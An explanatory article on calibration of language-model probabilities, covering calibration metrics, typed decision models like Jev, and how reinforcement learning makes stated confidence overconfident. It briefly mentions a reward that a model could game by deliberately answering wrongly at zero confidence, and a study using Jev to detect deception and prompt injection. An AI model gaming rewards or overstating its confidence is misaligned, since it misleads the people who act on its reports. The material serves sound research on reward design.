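# Calibration of language-model probabilities under distribution shift and in composed workflows

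## What a calibrated probability from a language model claims

Calibration is agreement between a forecaster's probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. A weather service is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days to which it gave a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability it gives. Language models, which produce text by predicting it one fragment at a time, also yield probabilities, and programs now act on them without human review, routing a ticket, paying a claim or running a command when the probability is above some threshold. In September 2026, the company TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that returns only answers with probabilities attached, instead of writing text.

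Calibration would justify acting on a language model's probabilities, but it can fail in two ways. A model calibrated on one body of data may not be calibrated on another, a problem known as distribution shift. Calibration also applies to each judgement separately, so a program that combines several judgements through thresholds, branches and retries can make wrong final decisions more often than any single probability suggests.

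### The definition

Take a question with a yes-or-no answer, and let Y be 1 when the true answer is yes and 0 when it is no. The model is calibrated when

P(Y = 1 | stated probability = p) = p

for every p that it uses. Gather all the cases that received 0.9, and nine in ten of them turn out to be yes; gather those that received 0.3, and three in ten do. Simeone (2026), in the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, gives the condition in this form and extends it to questions with several options. Among all inputs that receive the same complete list of probabilities, each option must be right as often as its entry in the list.

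That is a lot to check when a question has many options, and many programs use only the top option. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026), an audit of Jev and a rival, uses a weaker condition called top-label calibration. The model's confidence is the probability it gives to the chosen option, and among answers with confidence c, a fraction c must be right. If a ticket router returns 0.70 for billing, 0.20 for technical and 0.10 for accounts, this condition tests only the 0.70.

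Top-label calibration pools "yes" and "no" answers given with the same confidence. Suppose a model answers "yes" with confidence 0.9 a hundred times and is right 80 times, and answers "no" with confidence 0.9 a hundred times and is always right. Then 180 of the 200 answers are right, and top-label calibration holds at 0.9. But a program that pays out money only on "yes" will make one wrong payment in five, so it needs the probability of "yes" itself to be calibrated.

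Calibration, as Brom stresses, is a property of groups of predictions and implies nothing about any single answer. A particular message either asks for a refund or does not, and no later discovery can show that its probability was really 0.9. Nor does the figure carry over to parts of the group that received it. Of 200 messages at 0.9, the hundred short ones might all be refund requests and the hundred long ones might include only 80. The whole group comes out at 180 of 200, exactly as it should, and 0.9 is the wrong number for anyone who handles only the long messages. (A stricter condition, multicalibration, requires agreement within each of a listed set of groups as well.)

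A claim of calibration is incomplete unless it specifies the population it covers, including the question, the inputs and their source. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of the first 28 papers on Jev and similar systems, describes a study that used Jev to detect alignment failures. Pooled across all the study's benchmarks, the expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.047. On the median benchmark it was 0.168, because Jev's average probability differed from the actual failure rate on each benchmark. Quoting the pooled figure would therefore have misled someone using only one benchmark. A single model can also err in opposite directions on two different questions, according to *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of this kind.

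### Calibration without information

A calibrated model can be useless. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 messages, 200 of which ask for a refund, and three models estimate the probability that each message asks for one.

| Model | Probability returned | Actual refund requests | Calibrated | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 for all 1,000 | 200 | Yes | 800 |
| B | 0.90 for 200 messages, 0.025 for 800 | 180 and 20 | Yes | 960 |
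| C | 0.60 for the same 200, 0.40 for the same 800 | 180 and 20 | No | 960 |

Model A gives every message a probability of 0.20, which is the base rate, or overall frequency, of refund requests. It is perfectly calibrated because exactly 20% of the messages are refund requests, but it doesn't help the shop decide which message to open first. Model B is also calibrated, and it sorts the messages by how likely they are to be refund requests. Unlike A, it has resolution, the degree to which a model's probabilities separate the cases that turn out true from those that do not. Model C sorts the messages as B does and gives the same answers, so its accuracy is also 96%, but it is badly calibrated, since nine in ten of the messages it puts at 0.60 are refund requests.

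Simeone points out that a model is calibrated if it returns the true probability of each outcome given everything in the input, and also if it ignores the input and always returns the outcome's overall frequency. He illustrates accuracy and calibration with two curves, one showing the distribution of the probabilities a model returns on cases that are truly yes and the other showing the same for cases that are truly no. The less the curves overlap, the more accurate the model is. Calibration constrains their relative heights. If yes and no are equally common, the first curve must be nine times as high as the second at 0.9.

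A decision-maker can take calibrated probabilities at face value. In Simeone's account, treating them as the true probabilities and picking the action with the highest expected payoff does as well on average as any policy that uses only those probabilities. Model A gives every message the same probability, so for its owner this may mean treating every message alike. That is the best policy available from a constant probability, so calibration by itself guarantees little.

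### Which number, and of what event?

If you ask an ordinary language model whether a customer wants a refund, several numbers could be taken as its probability of "yes", but they are probabilities of different events.

The most basic probability a language model gives is the next-token probability, which it assigns to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Multiplying these along a sentence gives the probability that the model writes that exact string, rather than another with the same meaning. Suppose that, when asked whether a customer wants a refund, the model would reply "Yes" half the time, "They do" a quarter of the time and "Correct" a tenth of the time. The string "Yes" then has probability 0.50 and the meaning *yes* has 0.85, but neither is the probability that the customer wants a refund. Training gives little reason to expect them to match it because, as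 Brom points out, neither learning to predict the next token nor later tuning to human preferences requires the probability of an answer to match how often that answer is right.

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer. To make long and short answers comparable, Spotify's *Building Confidence* (2024), an engineering case study, averages the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. Three tokens at 0.9 each then score 0.9 after converting back from logarithms, while their product is 0.73. The averaged score is no longer the probability that the model writes the answer.

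When only a few answers are allowed, a program can take the model's probability for each and rescale them to sum to one. Suppose "yes" has probability 0.30 and "no" has 0.10 as the first word, with the other 0.60 spread over openings such as "The customer". Rescaling raises "yes" to 0.75, which is the probability that the model writes "yes" *given that* it writes one of the two. This leaves out the 0.60 on other openings, which can matter. Tang and Zheng cite earlier work in which the first-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models disagreed with the answers those models would actually generate. The rescaled probabilities also change with the wording and order of the options, which is why *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026), on using ordinary language models to choose among options, corrects for label and position bias as well as adjusting the confidence.

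A program can also ask the model to state its confidence, as in "yes, 90% sure". This verbalised confidence is at least nominally about whether the answer is right, but it is generated text, and nothing ties it to the token probabilities. TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that confidence obtained this way tends to be too high and inconsistent. He has a commercial interest in this claim because he sells the alternative, and according to Tang and Zheng, the company's comparison software asks rival models to state their probabilities instead of reading them from the tokens.

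The remaining option is to ask the same question ten times and count the matching answers. CVS Health's *Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification*, a software tutorial, computes confidence scores from the consistency of repeated responses. If nine of ten replies mean yes, a simple count gives 0.9, which estimates the chance that the model's next reply will also mean yes. Counting by meaning groups "Yes" with "They do", whereas token probabilities treat them separately. But a model that makes the same mistake every time still scores 1.0 on a simple count.

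Any of these numbers might track correctness, and a correction fitted on labelled examples might make it do so more closely. But the way a program obtains the numbers doesn't guarantee that they track correctness.

### Typed decision models

A typed decision model is designed to directly estimate the probability that an answer is right. A request contains a *state*, which is the text or data to judge, and one or more questions, each with an instruction and usually a set of options that the caller defines. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes three common types of question. A choice question selects among named options, a score question places the state on an ordered scale, and a boolean question (which TypeSafe calls "noul") returns one probability that a statement is true. The model can take several questions about the same state at once and evaluates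 each without access to its other answers. Tang and Zheng treat the probabilities themselves as the product, and code is supposed to threshold, rank or route on them, not just take the top answer.

Jev, which entered early access on 15 September 2026, is the first commercial model sold under this description. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) reproduces its output for a support ticket from a customer whose payouts kept bouncing and who had to pay two contractors by Friday. Jev gave a probability of 0.97 that the ticket should go to the billing team, 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day, 0.66 that the customer's level of annoyance was "frustrated", and 0.07 that the customer was asking for a refund.

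TypeSafe's Almeida describes these probabilities as calibrated, credits a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, and says that Jev "can't" hallucinate. The last claim is true in the narrow sense that a model confined to the caller's options cannot invent another. It can still choose the wrong one, and Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* mentions misclassification, adversarial attacks and over-literal reading among Jev's weaknesses. A fixed list of options also doesn't help when the right answer is missing from it, because the probabilities must still sum to one over the options the caller supplied.

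TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, training data or reward, so outsiders can test the claim of calibration only by checking Jev's answers. Laya, a model of the same type, has public weights. Brom reports from its code that its training reward uses strictly proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability. He adds that this describes the training objective and does not guarantee how the trained model will perform on new data. The approach also differs less from older methods than the marketing implies. In the papers that Tang and Zheng reviewed, the typed output itself had not been shown to be more accurate than rescaled option probabilities from comparable language models.

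The field labelled "confidence" in these systems needs care. Jev's is not the probability of the chosen option. For a question with K options and a top probability p, *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the documented formula as

c = (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K),

which is 0 when all options are equally probable and 1 when one option has everything. A threshold of 0.85 on this score therefore means a top probability of 0.925 with two options and about 0.89 with four. Laya's "confidence" field measures something else again, how concentrated the whole list of probabilities is, using entropy. With three or more options the two measures can rank cases in opposite orders. The list (0.64, 0.18, 0.18) has a higher top probability than (0.60, 0.40, 0), yet it scores 0.18 on Laya's measure against 0.39 for the other. Calibration, as defined above, applies to the top probability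 and to neither of these derived scores.

### A refund workflow

TypeSafe AI presents Jev as a component of larger programs, where users set the thresholds for acting automatically or requesting review and combine decisions in code. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a program that asks "Is the customer requesting a refund?" and moves to a second question if the confidence is above, say, 85%. A slightly different version of this program illustrates most of what can go wrong.

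A customer writes to a shop. The state consists of the message, the order record and the text of the refund policy. One model call, the *request component*, returns the probability that the customer is asking for a refund. Another, the *policy component*, returns the probability that the claim meets the policy. Each component has a gate, a rule in the shop's code that accepts a "yes" when its probability is at least 0.85. If a case passes both the *request gate* and the *policy gate*, the program takes the *refund branch* and pays the refund at once. All other cases, including those with a confident "no", take the *escalation branch* to a stronger model or an employee. A gate's coverage is the share of cases it accepts, and the workflow's coverage is the share of messages that end in an automatic refund.

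There is no special reason to use 0.85 as the cutoff. Snowflake's *Measure, Don't Guess* calls such a cutoff arbitrary until someone measures its effect on the actual workload. Snowflake has its own decision model in private preview.

Suppose both components are calibrated on the messages this shop receives. Nine in ten messages that the request component scores at 0.9 ask for a refund, and nine in ten claims that the policy component scores at 0.9 meet the policy. An automatic refund is correct only if the same message asks for a refund and makes a claim that meets the policy, and neither component returns the probability that both are true. Also, the policy component's answer can trigger a payment only for messages that pass the request gate, but the shop checked the component's calibration on a broader group. If the shop assigns a probability to the refund being correct, it has to test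 separately whether that probability matches how often refunds are correct, which is called end-to-end calibration.

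## How calibration is measured and tested

To test calibration, a tester groups checked answers by similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that were right. Suppose the shop's staff check 1,000 answers from the request component, including both "yes" and "no" answers. For simplicity, suppose the component returns only three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
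|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 460 | 0.92 | −0.03 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 225 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 130 | 0.65 | +0.05 |

### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots these groups as points, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the component is overconfident at 0.95 and 0.80, where the points lie below the diagonal, and underconfident at 0.60, its lowest confidence level, where the point lies above it. The diagram should also show the number of answers behind each point, since a large gap in a group of five may be due to chance.

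Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It takes the size of each gap, ignores the sign, and weights it by the group's share of the answers:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.04.

The component's confidence is off by four percentage points on average. If the gaps kept their signs, the underconfident group would offset part of the overconfidence, and the difference would be only 0.02, since average confidence over all 1,000 answers is 0.835 and accuracy is 0.815. Some researchers instead square the gaps, average them and take the square root, which weighs large gaps more heavily and gives 0.041 here. ECE figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

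### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. It is calculated without grouping the answers. At a stated probability of 0.95, a right answer adds 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.9025. Lower scores are better, and the score for the 1,000 answers is 0.140.

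The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split this number into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base-rate uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the weighted average of the squared gaps in the table: 0.5 × 0.03² + 0.3 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.05² = 0.0017. Resolution uses the distance of each group's accuracy from the overall accuracy of 0.815. The three distances are 0.105, 0.065 and 0.165, and their weighted average square is 0.0122. Base-rate uncertainty is 0.815 × 0.185 = 0.1508, the score of a forecaster who gives every answer a probability of 0.815. Then 0.0017 − 0.0122 + 0.1508 comes to 0.140. (The split is exact because all answers in a group have the same confidence. Groups that cover a range of values leave a small remainder.)

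For the shop, this split is more useful than the ECE. If the staff replaced 0.95 with 0.92, 0.80 with 0.75 and 0.60 with 0.65, they would remove all the miscalibration but lower the Brier score only from 0.140 to 0.139. Nearly all of the remaining loss arises because the component's confidence differs little between its right and wrong answers. The constant forecast of 0.815 has an ECE of zero on these data, which is better than the component's, but its Brier score of 0.151 is worse.

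Brier scores from different populations are not comparable, though. If only 2% of messages asked for a refund, a constant forecast of 0.02 would score about 0.02 without any skill, far better than the component above. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of the theory, adds that a large squared error can mean either that the outcome is inherently random or that it follows a pattern too complex for the model to learn, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

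### Why honest probabilities win under a proper score

The Brier score is proper, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster reports p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which reaches its minimum of zero when p equals q. If the true chance is 0.7, an honest report of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, while a report of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.25.

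The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper. Its expected value is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope in p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the expected score is again lowest when p equals q. In the same example, an honest report of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.61, and a report of 0.9 has 0.76. The absolute difference between probability and outcome isn't proper, because an honest 0.7 has an expected score of 0.42 under that rule, while a report of 1 has a lower one, 0.30.

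The two proper scores penalize confident mistakes differently. A wrong answer at 0.99 receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score, close to the maximum of 1, and 4.6 under the logarithmic score, which has no maximum. Tang and Zheng report that Jev's probabilities come in steps of 0.01 from 0.01 to 1.00. One wrong answer at 1.00 makes the average logarithmic score infinite unless the tester caps the probabilities first.

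*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) uses a correspondence between proper scores and decision problems. Every bounded proper score equals the payoff from some decision problem in which the decision-maker trusts the stated probability, and every such problem with bounded payoffs yields a proper score.

ECE lacks this protection against dishonest reports. Suppose a forecaster gave a 50% chance of rain yesterday, the day stayed dry, and the forecaster knows for certain that it will rain today. If the forecaster honestly reports 100%, the ECE over the two days is 0.25, because no rain followed the 50% forecast. If the forecaster reports 50% again, rain follows one of the two 50% forecasts, and the ECE drops to zero. The Brier score instead rises from 0.125 for the honest forecast to 0.25 for the false one. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*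 (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) describes this weakness as common to most measures of calibration. Training or selecting a model by ECE alone therefore rewards hedging.

### Bins and small samples

Real models often return a different probability for every answer, so the tester has to sort the probabilities into bins before computing accuracy. Testers usually use 15 bins of equal width between 0 and 1, but the result depends on the choice of bins. Suppose the shop's staff had used two bins with 500 answers each, so that the answers at 0.80 and 0.60 shared one. Average confidence in the shared bin would be 0.72 and accuracy 0.71, a gap of 0.01. The ECE would be 0.02 instead of 0.04, even though the component's answers were the same, because its overconfidence at 0.80 and underconfidence at 0.60 would offset each other.

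Finer bins prevent some of this cancelling, but each bin holds fewer answers, so its accuracy varies more by chance. If ten answers each have a 0.8 chance of being right, often seven or nine of them will be right. ECE counts any such gap as an error, whatever its direction, so these chance gaps raise the total. *V-ECE* (2026) explains that this makes an ECE computed in the usual way positive even for a perfectly calibrated model.

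Roelofs, Cain and colleagues measured this bias by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020). They fitted curves to the output of an image classifier, used them to generate data from a hypothetical, perfectly calibrated model, and computed the binned ECE a million times on samples of 200. The estimates were systematically large although the true error was zero. With unlimited data, the binned ECE instead understates the true error because errors cancel within bins. The number of bins that minimised the bias grew with the sample size. Bins with equal numbers of cases were less biased than bins of equal width.

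The simplest safeguard is to estimate the ECE a perfectly calibrated model would show on the same sample. The tester keeps the model's stated probabilities but replaces the real outcomes with random ones, so that each answer at 0.95 has a 95% chance of being correct. The tester then computes the ECE and repeats the procedure many times. This fits the view of calibration in Gopalan and Hu's survey, where a model is calibrated if pairs of stated probability and real outcome follow the same distribution as pairs with outcomes drawn this way.

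For the shop's 1,000 answers, the simulated ECE of a perfectly calibrated component averages about 0.015 and reaches the measured 0.04 in roughly one sample in a thousand, so the shop's component is miscalibrated. If the staff had checked only 100 answers in the same proportions, a perfectly calibrated component would have shown an average ECE of about 0.047, and a measured 0.04 would have been no evidence of miscalibration.

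Statisticians have also built estimators that correct for the bias. One subtracts an estimate of the chance error in each bin. Another, proposed by Roelofs and colleagues, keeps adding equal-sized bins while accuracy rises with confidence from bin to bin. They tested whether the correction changes which of three recalibration methods is chosen for each of ten image classifiers. Choosing by standard ECE gave the method with the lowest true error, by their best estimate, for three classifiers, while choosing by their version did so for seven. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives limits on the bias for both kinds of bins and the number of bins that minimises it. *V-ECE* instead fits the relation between confidence and accuracy on one part of the data and measures the error on another, where a bad fit can only make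 the estimate smaller.

According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator is guaranteed to approach the true squared ECE without some assumption about the data. The usual assumption is that accuracy changes gradually with confidence. This is plausible for most models, but it can't be established from the sample alone.

### Errors that cancel across datasets

Errors can cancel between whole datasets, just as they can inside a bin. Suppose a model gives every case in two equally large datasets a probability of 0.30, and the event happens in 10% of the cases in one and 50% of the cases in the other. The model is perfectly calibrated on the pooled data but off by 0.20 on each dataset. No choice of bins on the pooled data will reveal this, because all the cases have the same stated probability.

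The study of alignment failures mentioned earlier, *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026), is a real example. It tested whether Jev could recognise ten kinds of bad behaviour in other language models, including deception, prompt injection (following instructions hidden in outside text) and sycophancy (giving in to the user's opinion). On 31 benchmarks, Jev answered one general yes-or-no question about each interaction. The pooled ECE was 0.047, and the median ECE for a single benchmark was 0.168.

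Part of that difference comes from small samples, since the study's benchmarks average about 160 interactions each. To account for this, Guo and colleagues simulated the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get on each benchmark, and the median was 0.074. Jev's ECE was above the 95th percentile of the simulated values on 24 of the 31 benchmarks. A perfectly calibrated model would be expected to exceed that threshold on only one or two.

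Jev ranked cases well. On the median benchmark, it gave a randomly chosen failure a higher probability of failure than a randomly chosen non-failure about 90% of the time. But its average probability differed from the actual failure rate by a median of 0.125, and was too high on some benchmarks and too low on others. Automatic scorers produced most of the labels, and their errors could look like miscalibration. However, six of the eight benchmarks with validated labels also showed more calibration error than chance would explain.

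A dataset can also be divided by difficulty. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) reports Jev's ECE on eight levels of difficulty with 180 tasks each. On unaltered inputs, the ECE was below 3% on levels 1 to 5 and between 5% and 10% on levels 6 to 8. For agents, which are language models that take many steps towards a goal, the position within the run also matters. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) collected runs of up to 50 steps from four models and found that pooling all their confidence measurements hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the run.

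### Testing the top answer or every option

The calculations so far cover only the confidence of the chosen answer. Suppose a router gives each of 100 tickets a probability of 0.70 for billing, 0.20 for technical and 0.10 for accounts, and the right team is billing for 70 of them, technical for 10 and accounts for 20. The top answer is perfectly calibrated, but the other two probabilities are swapped. This is harmless if the program uses only the top answer, but if it also sends a copy to the second most likely team, it will choose technical even though accounts is right more often.

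A tester can check each option separately, for example by gathering all the tickets that received about 0.20 for technical and counting how many belonged there. This would expose the swapped probabilities and the earlier case in which "yes" is overconfident and "no" offsets it. The full condition is much harder to test because it groups cases by their complete list of probabilities. With probabilities rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 66 possible lists for three options, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten, so a thousand checked answers cannot fill the groups.

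*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) offers a compromise by measuring squared calibration error over the k most probable options, where the tester chooses k. It also corrects for bias and provides a confidence interval. A proper score doesn't require groups. The Brier score for several options adds up the squared differences between probabilities and outcomes over the whole list, so the swapped probabilities worsen the router's expected score by 0.02 per ticket even though its top answer is faultless.

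The tester also has to compare accuracy with the top probability. Comparing it with Jev's "confidence" field would make a perfectly calibrated model look underconfident.

### Smooth measures of calibration

Some of the problems with binning come from ECE itself, which can change sharply when forecasts barely change. Hartline and colleagues describe a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always rains. The ECE is 50.01%. Rounding every forecast to 50% changes each one by only 0.01 percentage points but reduces the ECE to zero, because it rains on exactly half of all days. With binning, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of how many bins to use. In a similar example, Gopalan and Hu note that an odd number of equal-width bins puts both forecasts in the middle bin and removes the error, while an even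 number puts a boundary at 50% and restores it.

Smooth calibration error removes this jump. ECE is the largest possible average, over all cases, of a weight times the outcome minus the stated probability, where each stated probability has its own weight between −1 and 1. The average is largest when the weight is +1 wherever the stated probability is too low and −1 wherever it is too high. The smooth version also requires that the weights of any two probabilities differ by no more than the probabilities themselves do. The weights for 49.99% and 50.01% can then differ by at most 0.0002, so the two errors almost cancel.

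Smooth error lies between half the *distance to calibration* and the full distance. This distance is the average amount the forecasts would have to change to match those of some perfectly calibrated forecaster. In the rain example, it is 0.01%. Smooth error is also stable, since changing a model's probabilities by an average of d changes the error by at most 2d. Gopalan and Hu consider it efficient to estimate from a sample, which ECE in general is not.

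Limiting how quickly the weights can change makes the smooth error stable, but it also lets opposite errors partly cancel. On the shop's 1,000 answers the smooth error is 0.022, about half the ECE, because the weights for 0.80 and 0.60 can differ by only 0.20 and most of the underconfidence at 0.60 is offset by the overconfidence above it. A program that acts on a threshold can also make bad decisions when the smooth error is small, because its action changes abruptly at the threshold. In the rain example, someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% would be wrong every day, although the smooth error is almost zero.

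### What a sound test reports

Anyone reporting a calibration figure should also give the population tested, how the correct answers were established, and, for a hosted model, the exact version and the test date. If the program uses an answer only after it passes a gate, the test cases must have passed that gate too. They must also be separate from any cases used to fit a correction or choose a threshold.

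Sample size matters most in the group of answers that the program will act on. The shop needs about 460 checked answers at 0.95 to estimate their accuracy to within two percentage points with a 95% interval, and about 1,800 to estimate it to within one point. For its 500 answers at 0.95, the interval runs from about 0.90 to 0.94 and excludes 0.95, so the overconfidence is probably not due to chance. For its 200 answers at 0.60, the interval runs from 0.58 to 0.72 and includes 0.60, so the apparent underconfidence may be due to chance. These intervals assume that the answers are independent. If several cases come from one source, such as the same customer, the tester should resample whole sources, as Guo and colleagues did with items built from the same original.

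Reports should include results for subgroups as well as pooled results, at least by task, input source and difficulty. Tang and Zheng also ask for accuracy among the highest-confidence answers on each task, because programs accept those answers without review. Rare events need particular care. In a study of crash reports that they describe, Jev's probabilities implied that 4.8% of the labels applied, while human readers found that 2.7% did. The probabilities overstated the frequency by more than three quarters, even though the gap of 0.021 would look like a small calibration error.

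Comparing the model's proper score with that of a constant forecast on the same cases shows whether the model's probabilities carry any information. Published tests often do less than this. Tang and Zheng's review includes 17 papers that used a model's probabilities as calibrated, or described them as calibrated, and could be clearly coded. Four of these did not measure calibration. Of the 27 papers in the review that evaluated a model, 12 gave neither an interval nor a significance test for their main results.

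## How well calibrated language models are, and what training does to it

Pretraining favors calibrated predictions. In this first and longest stage of training, a language model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model to lower the log loss, or logarithmic score, of its predictions. This score is proper, so the expected loss is lowest when the model gives each possible next token its true probability.

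No real model gets that far, but a model can be well calibrated without doing so. Suppose the tokens to which a model assigns a probability of 0.8 occur only 70% of the time. Replacing each 0.8 with 0.7, and scaling up the other tokens' probabilities to match, would lower the average loss on those predictions by 0.028. The model could make this change without understanding the text any better, so training a large model on enough text should remove most errors of this kind.

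The result is calibration about text, which is not always calibration about the truth. If 60% of the pages that pose a question give the same wrong answer, a calibrated predictor assigns that answer a probability of 0.6. In a multiple-choice exam printed with its key, the token after "Answer:" is nearly always the right letter, so the two kinds of calibration coincide.

Small errors in token probabilities compound over longer answers. If a model gives each token of a 20-token answer a probability of 0.99 when 0.98 would be accurate, it gives the whole answer 0.82 when it should give 0.67. Confidence stated in words is even less closely tied to the model's accuracy, because pretraining teaches a model how often writers put "90% sure" in a given place, and those writers were describing their own knowledge, not the model's.

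### Before and after post-training

The early findings fit this account. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that large models' probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Results were also encouraging when models proposed an answer and then gave the probability that it was true. Their estimates of whether they could answer a question correctly at all were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

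Companies then turn the pretrained or "base" model into an assistant through post-training. This usually includes fine-tuning on example replies and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) compared the model's calibration on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training and found it clearly worse afterwards. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that asking models tuned on human feedback to state probabilities in words can partly address this, because the stated probabilities were often better calibrated than token probabilities. Later work found that the stated probabilities were overconfident too.

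A more recent paper, *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), still relies on the difference between base and post-trained models, using the base model to correct its post-trained version without labelled answers. In the paper's example, one predictor gives an event a 10% chance in half the cases and 70% in the other half, an average of 40%. A second, calibrated predictor always gives 50%, so the first predictor's average must be 10 points too low. The smallest correction under the Brier score raises its two forecasts to 20% and 80%. This improves the score by 0.01 whatever the true frequencies in the two halves, as long as they average 50%. On three families of models with 8 billion parameters, the method cut the post-trained models' ECE by over 40% on common multiple-choice benchmarks. It would probably not work so well if the base models were not better calibrated.

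The damage varies between models, however. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) asked two post-trained open models the same questions and read the probabilities of the allowed answers. Across 22 multiple-choice datasets, the smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B, gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.936 but was right 72.8% of the time. Its ECE was 0.208, compared with 0.063 for Qwen3.8-27B.

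### Why rewarding right answers leads to overconfidence

Many companies now train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, giving 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Suppose a model can answer A or B, and A is right with probability 0.7. If the model answers A with probability r, its expected reward is

0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r,

which is highest at r = 1. Log loss would have pulled r towards 0.7. The reward pushes it to certainty, although A is no more likely to be right than before.

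This reward doesn't depend on the confidence a model states in words, so nothing keeps that confidence accurate. It may drift upwards, because high stated confidence accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones, and training reinforces the whole response, including the stated confidence.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, measured the effect at Cohere Labs on models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. They trained both for 500 steps on about 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers and had them give a confidence with each answer. With a reward for right answers only, the larger model's accuracy on new problems of the same kind rose from 75% to 83%. But its confidence became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with a right answer getting higher confidence than a wrong one 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On GPQA, a set of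 difficult science questions, the larger model's accuracy was 0.599 and its ECE was 0.400. These add up to almost 1, which means its stated confidence was nearly 100% on almost every answer.

### Adding a proper score to the reward

One remedy is to reward accurate confidence as well. Finlay and colleagues describe a method from Damani and colleagues (2025) that adds a Brier score to the reward. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let c be the stated confidence. The reward is

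y + 1 − (c − y)².

If the answer is right with probability q and the model states confidence c, the expected reward is q + 1 − (c − q)² − q(1 − q). This is highest at c = q, where it equals 1 + q². Because 1 + q² grows with q, the model still gets more reward for choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the first y, which rewards correctness, the expected reward at c = q would be 1 − q(1 − q), which is as high at q = 0 as at q = 1. A model could then get the maximum reward by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence.

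Finlay and colleagues' method, CALIBER, has the model state its confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. The first number can only estimate how often the model solves problems like this one, while the second can also take the particular answer into account. If a model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the training target for the first number is 0.75 in all eight. The target for the second is 1 in the six successful attempts and 0 in the other two. The reward combines points for a right answer and a correct format with a squared-error term for each number.

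Training on all parts of the reward at once failed at first. All eight attempts share the same target for the first number, so that part of the reward hardly varied between them and the other parts outweighed it. The first number ended up taking only a handful of values. Finlay and colleagues therefore rewarded only the first number and the format for the first 400 steps on the smaller model and the first 100 on the larger one.

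The table gives the ECE of the confidence stated after answering. TriviaQA and SimpleQA are sets of short factual questions. None of the training problems resembled those in TriviaQA, SimpleQA or GPQA.

| Test | Model size | Before training | Right answers only | With Brier score | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New mathematics problems | 7B | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 |
| | 30B | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
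| GPQA | 7B | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 |
| | 30B | 0.248 | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 7B | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 |
| | 30B | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 |
| | 30B | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

Adding any proper score produces most of the improvement. CALIBER improves on this, but lowers mathematics accuracy by 0.9 and 1.6 percentage points compared with rewarding right answers alone. The mathematics figures are somewhat too favorable, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test problems to choose which saved version of each model to report. They made no further choices using the other three tests.

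To test whether it matters which target each number is trained on, they also trained models with the two targets swapped. The smaller model did slightly better on mathematics with the swap (0.024 against 0.028). But both models did worse on all three unfamiliar tests, and the larger model's ECE on GPQA rose from 0.025 to 0.143.

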